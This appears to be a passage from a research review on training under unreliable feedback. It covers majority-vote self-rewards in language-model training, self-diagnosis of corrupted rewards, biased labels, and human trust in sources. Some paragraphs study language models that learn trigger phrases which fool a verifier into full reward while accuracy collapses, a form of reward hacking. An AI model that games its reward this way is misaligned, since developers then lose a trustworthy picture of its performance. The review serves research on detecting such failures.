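When there is no answer key, some developers let a model grade itself. The model answers a question many times, and they reward each answer that matches the most common one. This resembles asking several raters, except that all the answers come from one model, so they are likely to share errors.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem. Two of them are 12, and the other eight are all different, including the correct answer, 15. The method rewards the two 12s. Seven of the ten rewards are still right, because the other seven wrong answers get 0. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were. The few wrong rewards can matter most, though. In the example, training makes only the wrong answer 12 more likely. The verifier passes two of the nine wrong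 answers and rejects the correct one, so J is −0.22.

The method can work well for a while if the most common answers are usually correct. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on one set of competition problems from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. *Mirage or Method?* found that the method still did worse than training with correct rewards, and that its gains did not carry over well to logic problems.

Longer training on larger datasets has produced poor results. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which every kind of self-generated reward eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable runs. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another experiment, the model's answers increasingly agreed with one another, and their accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent as the training reward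 rose.

Average accuracy can hide this damage. Across three models in one of the experiments, training eliminated correct answers on 21.6 percent of problems and introduced them on only 0.7 percent, while average first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. This can happen because training makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves most of the time, while eliminating correct answers that it gave in only a minority of attempts.

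A small amount of outside checking recovers most of the loss. Gupta and Joshi report three ways of adding it:

- One method rewarded the majority answer only if a computer could check a proof of it. Averaged over nine tests, one model scored 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained on correct answers.
- Another paid for correct answers to 20 percent of the problems. This prevented collapse when the method chose which problems to check, but not when it chose them at random.
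- A third gave more weight to answers that a rather unreliable tool supported. Only 25 to 39 percent of the answers the tool approved were correct, but the weighted vote beat the plain majority in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse.

A random audit can measure how often the majority answer is wrong, but checking the questions where that answer is likely to be wrong is more useful for keeping a model from learning wrong answers.

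### Reconciling the results

Some of these papers conclude that imperfect verifiers are good enough, and others that unreliable data are destructive. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and argue that differences in the type of error explain most of the conflict. In their view, the damage depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Random flips mostly slow learning. If the model can trigger an error at will, its performance plateaus or collapses. Systematic errors that it cannot trigger, such as a wrong answer key for a particular problem, either reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect.

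Differences in training explain some of the remaining disagreement. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. This could still be consistent with flips only delaying learning, because their training had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and both can turn slower learning into lower final accuracy. Their training also left out the usual limit on updates. Restoring that limit in a short test raised accuracy with flipped rewards by about 6 points, so some of the drop may have come from the training method.

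This is a convincing account of the results so far, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen models have often tolerated errors that harmed Llama models, and Qwen2.5-Math may have seen some of the test problems before. The trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results came from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. The studies also differed too much for Gupta and Joshi to combine effect sizes, so they compared only the directions of the effects.

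### Results that depend on knowing the answers

In all these experiments, the researchers had a better measure of success than the one used to train the model. That is how Egashira and colleagues could tell that "Certainly" had led to a plateau and "python" to a collapse. With either trigger, almost every answer earned a reward of 1, so a developer who saw only the rewards would have thought both models were doing extremely well.

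The methods for predicting damage have the same limitation. Like measuring J, calculating a trigger's conditional advantage requires answers already known to be correct or wrong, and someone must first suspect the trigger. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and could predict where the weak tests would reward wrong programs, but only because a much larger set of tests was available to check the samples. The experiments therefore show which errors are dangerous, but a developer without trusted checks cannot use them to find which errors a particular verifier makes.

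The need for known answers also limits what researchers can study. They chose arithmetic, maths and short programs largely because these are easy to check. Developers now use similar training in medicine and open-ended writing, where there may be no answer key and a language model often judges the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one such experiment, in which a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria and stronger models served as the reference. The share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria that the stronger models judged unmet rose from 39 to 65 percent during training.

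## Experiments on whether training behaviour reveals bias

A developer without trusted checks still has a detailed record of how much each training update changed the model, how confident its answers became and how quickly its errors shrank. If biased feedback produced a recognisable pattern in this record, a learner could detect the bias without knowing the correct answers.

The proofs about a single stream of feedback still apply, so this can work only if biased feedback differs in some way from honest feedback.

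### The case for watching training

The researchers who gave each item of experience a hidden reliability number think such differences are common enough to use. In January 2026 they introduced the term *epistemic identifiability under unobservable reliability* for the question of whether a learner can avoid confident false beliefs when it cannot observe which experiences are reliable. They proposed that the learner judge its experiences by how they affect its own training.

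The best argument that training behaviour can reveal bias is that real errors are rarely consistent. Honest feedback may be noisy, but it is consistent on average, so a learner's beliefs settle. Feedback from a faulty sensor or a careless rater often contradicts what the learner has already found out, so its beliefs keep changing. The proofs cover only false feedback that is perfectly consistent, and a learner might still detect much of the rest.

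Neural networks tend to learn the patterns that most labels share before they memorise the exceptions, so a wrong label often differs from the network's predictions for much of training. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared methods that rank images by this mismatch and flag as many images as there are wrong labels. One test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 20 percent of the labels wrong. The best method missed 9 percent of the errors when the wrong labels were random, and 18 percent when all the mislabelled images in a class were given the same wrong label. On four sets of real labelling errors, the best methods missed between 13 and 33 percent.

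Like removing outliers, this works only if most of the labels are right. The pattern of errors matters too. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created wrong labels by degrading images before a panel of programs labelled them. Two popular methods for training on noisy labels failed in ways they did not when a similar number of errors came from unreliable labellers.

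### The Monitor–Trust–Regulator loop

The January 2026 proposal is a general design called *Monitor–Trust–Regulator*, and the version that its designers tested is called *self-diagnosis*. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns rewards for running forward. A standard algorithm called PPO trained the robot's *policy*, its probabilities of choosing each action. Self-diagnosis adds three steps:

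1. The monitor looks at the latest 50 updates. It measures *policy drift* (how much the action probabilities changed), *action consensus* (how consistently the robot preferred the same action) and *entropy variance* (how much its uncertainty fluctuated).
2. Every 1,000 steps, the trust estimator fits two clusters to these measurements, one stable and one unstable. An experience's trust weight is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it belongs to the stable cluster.
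3. The regulator multiplies each experience's contribution to learning by its trust weight.

*Entropy* measures how evenly a learner spreads its probabilities. With two actions, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99-to-1 split has 0.08 bits.

An experience with a trust weight of 0.2 has a fifth of its usual influence, and it regains the rest if trust recovers. The weights are meant to change slowly. Updating them too often made trust follow short-term fluctuations, and updating them too rarely made it lag behind real changes in the feedback.

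The designers assume that the stable cluster is the reliable one, and nothing in the loop tests this assumption. The program also fits two clusters whether or not the feedback contains two kinds of experience.

### How trust responded

| Feedback | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 | Rose gradually to a moderate or high level |
| Random values in place of 30% of rewards, during the middle 40% of training | Fell to a steady low level, then recovered |
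| Every reward reversed, during the first 30% of training | Low at first, then recovered |

At first sight, trust distinguishes noise from bias. But the random replacements, which the researchers describe as systematic corruption, mislead the learner very little. The random values lay between −1 and 1, so they averaged zero. For an action with a true reward of r, the average observed reward is therefore

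0.7 × r + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7r

With random replacement, actions worth 2 and 1 appear to be worth 1.4 and 0.7 on average. This is technically a bias, but it scales every average reward by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. *On Training in Imagination* proves that zero-mean noise leaves the average update unchanged for a basic policy-learning method. By the same reasoning, random replacement shrinks the average update by 30 percent without changing its direction. Trust therefore fell even though the robot could still have learned the right behaviour from the feedback.

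Timing may explain part of the difference, because the random replacements began abruptly after a period of correct rewards, whereas the description of the noise test mentions no such switch. A fairer comparison would introduce both kinds of error at the same point in training, with the same scatter, so that only their averages differed.

Trust was low while every reward was reversed, which is a real bias. However, trust also started low and rose gradually when the feedback was only noisy, and a new robot's policy changes a lot under any feedback. To show that the reversal lowered trust, the researchers would need to compare trust during the reversal with trust during the same period of training on correct rewards.

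If the reversal never ended, the robot would learn to run backwards. It would receive exactly the same rewards as a robot whose designer wanted it to run backwards, so policy drift, action consensus and entropy would follow the same pattern in both. Self-diagnosis would therefore rate the feedback as equally trustworthy in both cases, although the feedback is correct in only one. A bias that is consistent from the start does not contradict anything the learner has already learned.

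### Whether self-diagnosis improved performance

The researchers also measured how well the robots ran after training with random replacements. In one test, the replacements could occur in any state, and in the other, only in a certain range of states.

| Where rewards were corrupted | PPO alone | PPO with self-diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 805 (standard deviation 137) | 854 (standard deviation 103) |
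| In some states only | 1,054 (standard deviation 182) | 1,914 (standard deviation 158) |

With corruption everywhere, self-diagnosis raised the average score by 50 points. The main results describe the standard deviations as the spread across five runs. On that reading, the standard error of the difference is

√((136.6² + 103.3²) / 5) ≈ 77

The gain is about two thirds of one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

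That calculation may not be the right one, because according to the appendix, the same figures cover the last ten evaluations. The worst scores, 383 for PPO alone and 634 with self-diagnosis, fit the appendix better. The 383 is about three standard deviations below the average, but in a set of five numbers, none can be more than two away. If the figures mix variation within runs and between runs, they don't provide a standard error for comparing the methods. The improvement in the worst score is also based on only one result from each method.

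The gain of 860 points with corruption in some states is much more impressive, and probably too large to be due to chance. This corruption can also change how states rank. If the random values average zero, a corrupted state worth 1.2 appears to be worth 0.84, less than an uncorrupted state worth 1.

Even so, a higher score doesn't prove that the robot identified the corrupted states. Smaller updates can make training steadier no matter which experiences they come from. Stronger evidence would be that trust was lower in the corrupted states than elsewhere, and that random weights with the same average did not produce the same gain. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of corruption they tested and leave deliberate, adaptive deception to later work.

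A follow-up with a different internal signal had weaker results. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, disrupted training from 23 saved starting points and compared PPO with a version that reduced its learning rate when it detected trouble. The modified version had the higher final score in 13 cases and recovered better in 12. A method with no effect would win at least 13 of 23 comparisons about a third of the time. The experiment also did not test unreliable rewards, because it corrupted only the updates, and the controller responded to drops in the robot's total reward, which was still correct.

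### Entropy as a warning sign

The self-diagnosis researchers also trained a small network to recognise digits. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, every 3 had the label "8" and every 5 had the label "6". The labels were correct after that, and accuracy recovered to about 98 percent. Entropy fell quickly while the labels were wrong and stayed low afterwards. The researchers interpret this as "epistemic lock-in", in which the network's answers recover but its internal beliefs remain distorted.

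A simpler explanation is that a network should be confident, and so have low entropy, when it is right 98 percent of the time. Low entropy at the end of training is evidence of damage only if a network trained on correct labels throughout ends with higher entropy.

The researchers then tested whether entropy could identify the steps with misleading labels, and reported an AUROC of 0.81. This means that a randomly chosen step with a misleading label has an 81% chance of having higher entropy than a randomly chosen step with a correct label. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

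But all the misleading steps came before all the correct ones. A detector that only counted steps would have an AUROC of 1 without looking at any labels. Entropy normally falls as a network learns, so the AUROC of 0.81 may reflect how far training had progressed. The researchers could check this by calculating the same figure for a network trained on correct labels throughout, or by putting the misleading labels in the middle of training.

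The link between entropy and wrong labels also depends on whether the errors are consistent. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, deliberately mislabelled some images in medical datasets. During training, entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones. The digits experiment showed the opposite pattern, probably because a network can learn "every 3 is an 8" as easily as it can learn the correct labels.

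High entropy also did not always mean a wrong label, because some correctly labelled images were hard to classify and their entropy followed almost the same path as that of mislabelled ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the network's prediction agreed with each label. On skin images with 20 percent of labels wrong, this raised their detection score from 45 to 59 out of 100. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged labels that were wrong.

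The wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang tested raised a language model's training rewards and also lowered its entropy, by 9 percent on average compared with correct keys. A developer who took confidence and high rewards as signs that training was going well would have preferred the wrong keys. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the change in entropy also depends on the training method. With completely random rewards, entropy fell when training limited the size of each update and rose when it did not.

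### Stable training with wrong results

*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the self-diagnosis work, examines the cases that most threaten that work. In these cases, learning stabilizes, or at least continues without visible trouble, while its results stay far from the truth.

The paper proves that this can happen even in a very well-behaved learning problem. Suppose a learner estimates the temperature of the cold room, starting from 0 degrees. At each step it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards its thermometer's reading. If the room is at 8 degrees and the thermometer is correct, the estimate approaches 8. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the estimate approaches 10. In both cases, the remaining gap shrinks by 10 percent per step, and after 50 steps the estimate is within about 0.05 degrees of the value it is approaching. The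 size of the updates therefore shows how close the estimate is to settling, but not whether it is settling on the right value.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, using school maths problems. They first trained it on correct solutions, then made a new training set in which 40 percent of the problems had altered solutions. In these problems, which involved percentages, ratios and fractions, they multiplied the final answer by 1.25, so that 40 became 50, and added a line of working to justify the change. The *training loss* measures how badly the model predicts the solutions it is learning from.

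| Steps of biased training | Training loss | Accuracy on the affected types of problem | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6% | 68% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6% | 70% |

The falling loss correctly indicated that the model had become very good at reproducing the solutions. By the end it had seen each one about 22 times, so a model trained on correct solutions for as long would probably have had a very low loss too. In another version, the model's own answers helped determine which problems had altered solutions. After 1,700 steps, its loss had fallen to 0.022 and its accuracy on the affected problems to 13 percent.

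Testing a model on examples it has not trained on does not reveal a bias that those examples share. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, using images in which every enlarged heart was X-rayed from the front and every normal one from the back. The network was 98 percent accurate on separate validation images chosen in the same way, but only 40 percent accurate on images that did not follow this pattern.

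A slowly growing bias can be even more misleading. Zhang and Li (2026), in an earlier paper also called *Stable but Wrong*, simulated measurements whose bias drifted over time. The estimates seemed more certain as their error grew, and the residuals looked normal. Without drift, the error shrank as usual.

Suppose the thermometer's bias grows by 0.001 degrees with every reading and its noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The typical error of the average falls to a minimum of 0.17 degrees after about 200 readings, then rises to 0.5 degrees after 1,000. The scatter of those 1,000 readings is 2.02 degrees instead of 2, which is too small a difference to notice. Comparing the first 500 readings with the last 500 would reveal the drift, because their averages differ by about four standard errors, but the learner still wouldn't know whether the room or the thermometer had changed.

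In a real example, Zhang and Li found that the average colour of a group of stars in a long-running sky survey drifted from year to year. They could attribute the drift to the survey's calibration because, according to physics, the average should stay constant.

### Flipped updates and shifted rewards

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the training of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and Walker, a two-legged one. Both had already trained on correct rewards for a million steps. The researchers then reversed the sign of each action's advantage with probability p, so that training sometimes discouraged good actions and encouraged bad ones. An advantage of A becomes, on average,

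(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

The factor 1 − 2p plays the same role as J in Rad and colleagues' account of unreliable verifiers. The table shows how much the robots' true scores changed after another million steps.

| Share of signs flipped | 1 − 2p | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | −21% | +15% |
| 50% | 0 | −84% | −44% |
| 70% | −0.4 | −98% | −98% |

The paper calls all of this bias, but only the 70 percent flips point the average update in the wrong direction. At 30 percent, the average update is smaller but still points in the right direction, which fits the mixed results. At 50 percent, the average update is zero and only noise remains. Noise alone can ruin a well-trained robot, because most random changes to a good way of walking make it worse. The large losses at 50 percent are therefore not evidence about undetected bias.

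The researchers also subtracted 1 from every reward that Hopper received, and its true score fell by 30 to 42 percent. A constant bias cancels in comparisons only if every attempt lasts equally long. Hopper's attempts end when it falls, so a robot that stays up longer loses more reward in total.

Suppose a careful gait earns 3 points per step for 1,000 steps, and a reckless one earns 4 points per step but ends in a fall after 700. Their true totals are 3,000 and 2,800. Subtracting 1 point from each step's reward lowers the totals to 2,000 and 2,100, which makes the reckless gait look better. The error in each reward is constant, but the error in the total depends on how many steps the gait lasts.

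This may not explain the whole drop. A sudden shift also makes the robot's existing predictions of future reward wrong, which can disrupt learning for a while. The researchers also compared each robot with its own earlier score, not with a robot that had kept training on correct rewards, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Training did not break down numerically, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they did not show that learning had settled.

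### Correcting an error that someone already suspects

Zhang and colleagues then asked how much outside evidence it takes to correct a settled mistake. They simulated an automated laboratory that searches for the best material by varying five properties. The search space had a broad region, A, that was easy to find, and a narrow, remote region, B, that was slightly better, with an average value of 0.73 compared with 0.67 around A. The program started with 32 measurements and chose 300 more, updating its predictions as it went.

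The researchers ran the search 20 times and kept the 19 runs in which the program still preferred A and had found no region better than A. They then added a few exact measurements to each run's history. The table shows how many of the 19 runs changed to the correct ranking.

| Where the measurements were added | 1 added | 2 added | 5 added | 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random locations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
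| Near B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| At or very close to B's centre | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Five measurements near B corrected every run, while five random ones corrected none. A random measurement is unlikely to land near a small region in five dimensions. If a region covers a fifth of the range of each property, it takes up 0.03 percent of the space, so the chance that any of ten random measurements lands there is about 0.3 percent. After the correction, the program ranked A and B correctly, but its predictions elsewhere did not improve as much.

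This mistake resembles that of the shop that never ordered from supplier B. The program went wrong mainly because it had collected too little evidence about B, so the result does not show that a few good measurements would outweigh many biased ones.

As a control, the researchers defined a second world for each run, with the same 332 measurements, in which A really was better. None of the added measurements made the program switch to B in that world. Before those additions, the program's history and predictions were identical in the two worlds, although it was right in one and wrong in the other.

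The other correction experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. During training, every picture of a car had a faint 4-by-4-pixel square in one corner. The labels were correct, but the network learned to rely on the square. Adding it to pictures of other things changed 33.5 percent of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2 percent for a network that had not trained on marked cars. The network trained on marked cars recognised only 48 percent of cars.

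The researchers then continued training with a small set of extra pictures. About half showed unmarked cars, and the rest were correctly labelled pictures of other things with the square added. A comparison group of networks received the same pictures without squares. Both groups also trained again on ordinary training pictures. The table shows how far the share of changed predictions fell.

| Extra pictures | With the square on other things | Without any squares |
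|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points |

With 50 targeted pictures, the share of changed predictions fell to about 10 percent and accuracy on cars rose to 80.5 percent. More pictures without squares did not help. The same targeted training did no evident harm to networks that had never learned to rely on the square.

In both experiments, the researchers knew what the mistake was before they corrected it. They knew that B was worth checking and that the square was irrelevant, and they had correct measurements or labels to use. Zhang and colleagues state that the experiments "do not provide a general method for automatically discovering unknown errors". They leave open whether a learner without a complete record of the truth could find such errors by seeking new evidence.

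## Experiments with people who must judge their sources

In the correction experiments with machine learners, the researchers already knew which belief was wrong, but people who hear a doubtful report seldom know this. A shopper who reads that a cheap laptop is faster than one at twice the price learns something about the laptop, but may also conclude that the reviewer is careless or was paid. The report is evidence about both the claim and its source, and the shopper has to decide how much to change their opinion of each.

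### How a surprising report lowers trust

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple Bayesian model of this, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe and test in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one asserts or denies a claim at random.

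Suppose a nurse says that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Beforehand, the listener gave this claim a probability of 10 percent and thought the nurse 70 percent likely to be reliable. The listener could hear the claim in two ways:

- The nurse is reliable and the claim is true: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- The nurse is unreliable and the coin favours the claim: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The total is 0.22, so the listener's probability that the nurse is reliable falls to 0.07 / 0.22, or 32 percent. The claim is true in all of the first case and a tenth of the second, so its probability rises to 0.085 / 0.22, or 39 percent. If the claim had started at 90 percent, trust in the nurse would have risen to 81 percent.

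If valium did cure coughs, the listener would have lost trust in the nurse for being right. Listeners judge a source by their own prior opinion, so a mistaken opinion lowers their trust in good sources. McGrew points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that agreement between independent witnesses can restore their credibility. If a second, equally trusted nurse independently says the same thing, the listener's confidence in the claim rises to 78 percent and trust in each nurse recovers to 64 percent, but this recovery is unjustified if both nurses learned the claim from the same bad textbook.

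An improbable report does not always lower trust either. In McGrew's example, a witness reports that ticket 417 won a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. That ticket had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, but a witness guessing at random would also name it only one time in 1,000, so the report gives no evidence about whether the witness is guessing.

### Whether people assume noise or bias

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source is uninformative, with a Youden's J of 0. A rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also includes sources that tend to report the opposite of the truth, which have a negative J. The first model implies that people should ignore a thoroughly unreliable source, while the second implies that they may believe a claim less after such a source asserts it.

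Collins, Olsson and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing they found claims on several topics, and to rate them again after learning who had made them. For example, a claim about valium came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Other participants rated the source before and after hearing the claim. The first pair of experiments had 99 and 131 participants, and the replications had 79 each.

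| Average change in rating | First experiments | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim from a reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim from an unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in a source after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in a source after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Unexpected claims clearly lowered trust in the first experiment, but the replication's interval (−0.64 to 0.22) is consistent with either a moderate drop or none. In a separate experiment, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust.

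In both experiments, belief fell after an unreliable source spoke, which suggests that people treated these sources as biased towards falsehood rather than as noisy. Of the experiments with people described here, these come closest to testing noise against bias, but they show only which kind of error people assume. The participants could not have found out which kind it was, because they had no series of reports to compare with the truth. If a source is actually random, assuming that it is biased can add errors, because people then believe the opposite of what it reports.

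### Trust in like-minded sources

A person's own opinions can be a poor check on sources even when they are only slightly biased. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model a person who follows many political issues and never learns the truth about any of them. On each issue, the person forms a rough view from experience and reasoning, then compares it with what a source reports. Four correlations describe the situation:

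- a, between the person's own views and the truth
- b, between the person's own views and a party line
- α, between the source's reports and the truth
- β, between the source's reports and the party line

If the party line is unrelated to the truth, the correlation between the person's views and the source's reports is aα + bβ. The person can observe this correlation, but is certain of having no bias and so assumes that b is zero. All the agreement then seems to come from the source's accuracy, which the person estimates by dividing by a:

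trust = α + (b/a) × β

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.15, the party line accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in the person's views.

| Source | Accuracy α | Bias β | Correlation with the person's views | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Like-minded | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.165 | 0.83 |
| Opposed | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.045 | −0.23 |

The person trusts the like-minded source most, although the neutral one is far more accurate. The bias has such a large effect because the person's own views are poor evidence, which makes a small difference in agreement seem highly informative. If the bias were the same but a were 0.6, trust in the like-minded source would be only 0.48, and the person would prefer the neutral one.

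Someone with the opposite bias would prefer the opposing source, so two people with small biases can end up in severe and lasting disagreement. Gentzkow and colleagues show that following a wide range of sources may narrow the gap, leave it unchanged or widen it, because each person judges every source by the same biased views. People who are unsure of their own accuracy can also become overconfident. If their views agree with the reports more closely than their real accuracy could explain, they conclude that they are better judges than they thought.

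The shoppers who never agreed about a product started with different beliefs about how accurate reviews were. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, people disagree because they are certain, without good reason, that their own reasoning is neutral. That is a strong assumption, but Gentzkow and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people underestimate their own biases, and they get similar results when people allow for a small bias. They also prove that someone with no trusted standard to compare a source against could never tell whether the source was accurate, useless or exactly backwards. The model is a theory, not an experiment, and it applies best where the truth never becomes known. It applies less well to weather forecasts, which people can check the next day.

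### Interpretive blindness

Trust in a source can also harden when a person never compares it with anything else. Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, call the result *interpretive blindness*. In their example, a learner relies on one growing body of testimony, such as a news feed, and starts out 60 percent sure of the hypothesis that supports it. Each instalment has a probability of 0.8 under that hypothesis and 0.2 under the alternative. Each one therefore multiplies the odds by four, and the learner's confidence rises to 86, 96 and then 99 percent.

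Asher and Hunter also assume that the more the learner trusts the feed, the more it treats anything the feed omits or contradicts as false. They prove that belief in outside evidence then falls towards zero, so the learner ends up with no evidence that could correct it. A rule such as "check whether the source can answer its critics" may not help, because some testimony is *argumentatively complete*, meaning that its source can answer any objection, as a skilled climate-change denier can.

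Asher and Hunter present this blindness as a natural consequence of Bayesian inference, but it depends on how the learner interprets repetition. In their model, instalments that only repeat earlier content still raise the learner's trust. A learner who realised that the feed would repeat itself whether or not it was trustworthy would consider a repeat equally likely either way, so its trust would not change. The fault therefore lies in the learner's assumptions about how the feed chooses its content. Asher and Hunter suspect that real social-media algorithms choose content in the way their proofs require, but they have not shown this.

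### Learning from agents who sometimes lie

In *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (*eLife*), Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran tested how people learn when they know how reliable each source is. In the main study, 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. They never saw whether they had won. Instead, one of three computerised agents reported the result, sometimes reporting a win as a loss or a loss as a win.

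Participants knew from a star rating how often each agent told the truth, and had to pass a quiz on the instructions before starting. The three-star agent was always truthful, the two-star agent was truthful 75 percent of the time and the one-star agent 50 percent. Each person completed eight blocks of 45 choices, with three pairs of machines in each block, and earned a bonus that depended on the true results.

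Because the lies were random, this experiment tests how people handle noise of a known size, not whether they can detect bias. The star ratings serve as reliability labels, and the agents' values of J are 1, 0.5 and 0. For someone who knew the payout rates, a win reported by the three-star agent would triple the odds that the chosen machine was the better one. The same report would multiply the odds by 1.67 if it came from the two-star agent and leave them unchanged if it came from the one-star agent.

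The table shows how strongly feedback affected whether people repeated a choice, and the weights on reported wins and losses in a fitted learning model.

| Agent | Effect on repeating a choice | Weight of a reported win | Weight of a reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-star | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| Two-star | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| One-star | 0.25 | 0.61 | −0.03 |

People learned more from more credible agents, as a Bayesian learner would. To look for departures from Bayesian learning, the researchers simulated learners who applied Bayes' rule to the stated truth rates, and others who applied it to rates estimated from each participant's choices. They found four differences:

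- People learned from the one-star agent, whose reports were worthless. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after it reported a win than after it reported a loss.
- They learned too much from the three-star agent, especially when a less credible agent had just reported on the same pair of machines.
- They gave more weight to wins than to losses, whereas the Bayesian models predicted the reverse.
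- They gave extra weight to reports that were likely to be true, such as a win on the better machine, beyond what any of the other models predicted.

An earlier study with 104 people produced mostly similar results, but its participants did not learn from the one-star agent. They dealt with one pair of machines at a time instead of three, so they may have found it easier to ignore useless reports. The instructions also said the one-star agent lied half the time without explaining that this made its reports random, which some participants may not have realized.

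### Objections to the Bayesian comparison

A reviewer for *eLife* objected that the Bayesian models were "rather simple". Vidal-Perez and colleagues had allowed for various biases in their other learning models, but had not given the Bayesian ones the same flexibility. The reviewer argued that a Bayesian model with habits, emotions or a preference for recent information might explain the same choices. In reply, the researchers clarified that they were comparing people with an idealised learner who follows the task's instructions, and left richer models to future work. The reviewer accepted this, but wrote that further simulations "would have been ideal".

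The results give the objection some support. A non-Bayesian model fitted 71 percent of participants better than the Bayesian model with the stated truth rates. It fitted only 54 percent of participants better than the Bayesian model with estimated rates, a share not clearly different from half. The experiment therefore shows that people did not follow the instructions perfectly, but it does not rule out Bayesian learning in general.

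Another reviewer questioned whether less credible feedback made people favour good news more. In the main study, the gap between the weights for wins and losses was similar for all three agents, at 0.58, 0.71 and 0.64. The preference grew only when measured relative to the total amount learned, which was smaller for less credible agents. People who tend to repeat choices regardless of feedback can also appear to favour good news. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found in simulations that this tendency could produce a weaker version of the same pattern, and they now call the evidence equivocal. The reviewer suggested sometimes giving feedback when people have not made a choice, which would separate the two explanations.

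### Random outcomes and a changing world

A surprising outcome may also mean that the world has changed. If the cold room's thermometer jumps from 10 degrees to 13, the reading may be noisy or the room may have warmed up. Psychologists call this kind of real change *volatility*. Experiments on volatility test whether people can tell it from noise. They don't test whether people can tell noise from bias, and a person who separates noise from volatility perfectly could still miss a constant bias.

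The distinction matters because noise and volatility call for opposite responses. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use a standard formula for the *learning rate*, the fraction of the distance that an estimate should move towards the latest observation:

learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the learner's uncertainty about the previous value, v is the volatility and s is the variance of the noise. With w = 1, v = 1 and s = 2, the estimate should move halfway. It should move only a fifth of the way if s rises to 8, and four fifths if v rises to 7 instead.

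Noise and volatility both make outcomes more scattered, so a learner can easily confuse them, but the order of the outcomes helps tell them apart. A real change usually persists into the next observation, while a random error does not, so volatility raises the correlation between successive outcomes and noise lowers it. Piray and Daw show in simulations that a learner who cannot detect noise mistakes it for change and updates too much, while one who cannot detect change mistakes it for noise and updates too little.

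Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, found people making the first mistake. Seventy participants chose between two shapes that brought wins and losses of varying size, and had to work out from the outcomes alone how noisy and volatile they were. Their learning rates rose with volatility, as they should. More noise did not consistently lower their learning rates, and raised them when volatility was low.

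An ideal Bayesian program responded correctly to both noise and volatility. Its behaviour came to resemble the participants' when Pulcu and Browning made its estimates of the two coarser, but not when they removed its ability to track changes in either one. They conclude that people estimate noise, but so imprecisely that they mistake some of it for change.

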